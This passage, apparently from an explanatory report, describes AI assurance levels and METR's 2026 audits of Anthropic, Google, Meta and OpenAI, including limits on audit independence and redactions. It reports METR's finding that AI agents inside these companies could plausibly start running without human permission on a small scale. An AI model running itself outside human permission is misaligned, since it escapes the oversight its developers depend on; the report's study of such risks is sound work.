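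Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as the highest level in current practice and AAL-4 as not yet feasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily, but described both dates as uncertain. Most outside evaluators at the time had the same access as ordinary users.

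### Audits in 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has since had considerably more access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and a wide range of confidential information. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation very hard to stop.

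The companies had no right to approve the report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could have withdrawn without the public finding out. Companies could remove confidential details, and METR disclosed these removals only if it considered the details highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced its decisions.

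For a second, deeper assessment of one company, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic called this "employee-like access". METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

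The assessment resembles AAL-2 in its length and its interviews, although METR was measuring the pace of research, not auditing Anthropic's safety practices as a whole. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and describes the important redactions as far as it can. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

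Despite the redactions, METR questioned one of the company's judgements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will have a legal right to documents that METR sees only by agreement, but the companies they audit will pay them.
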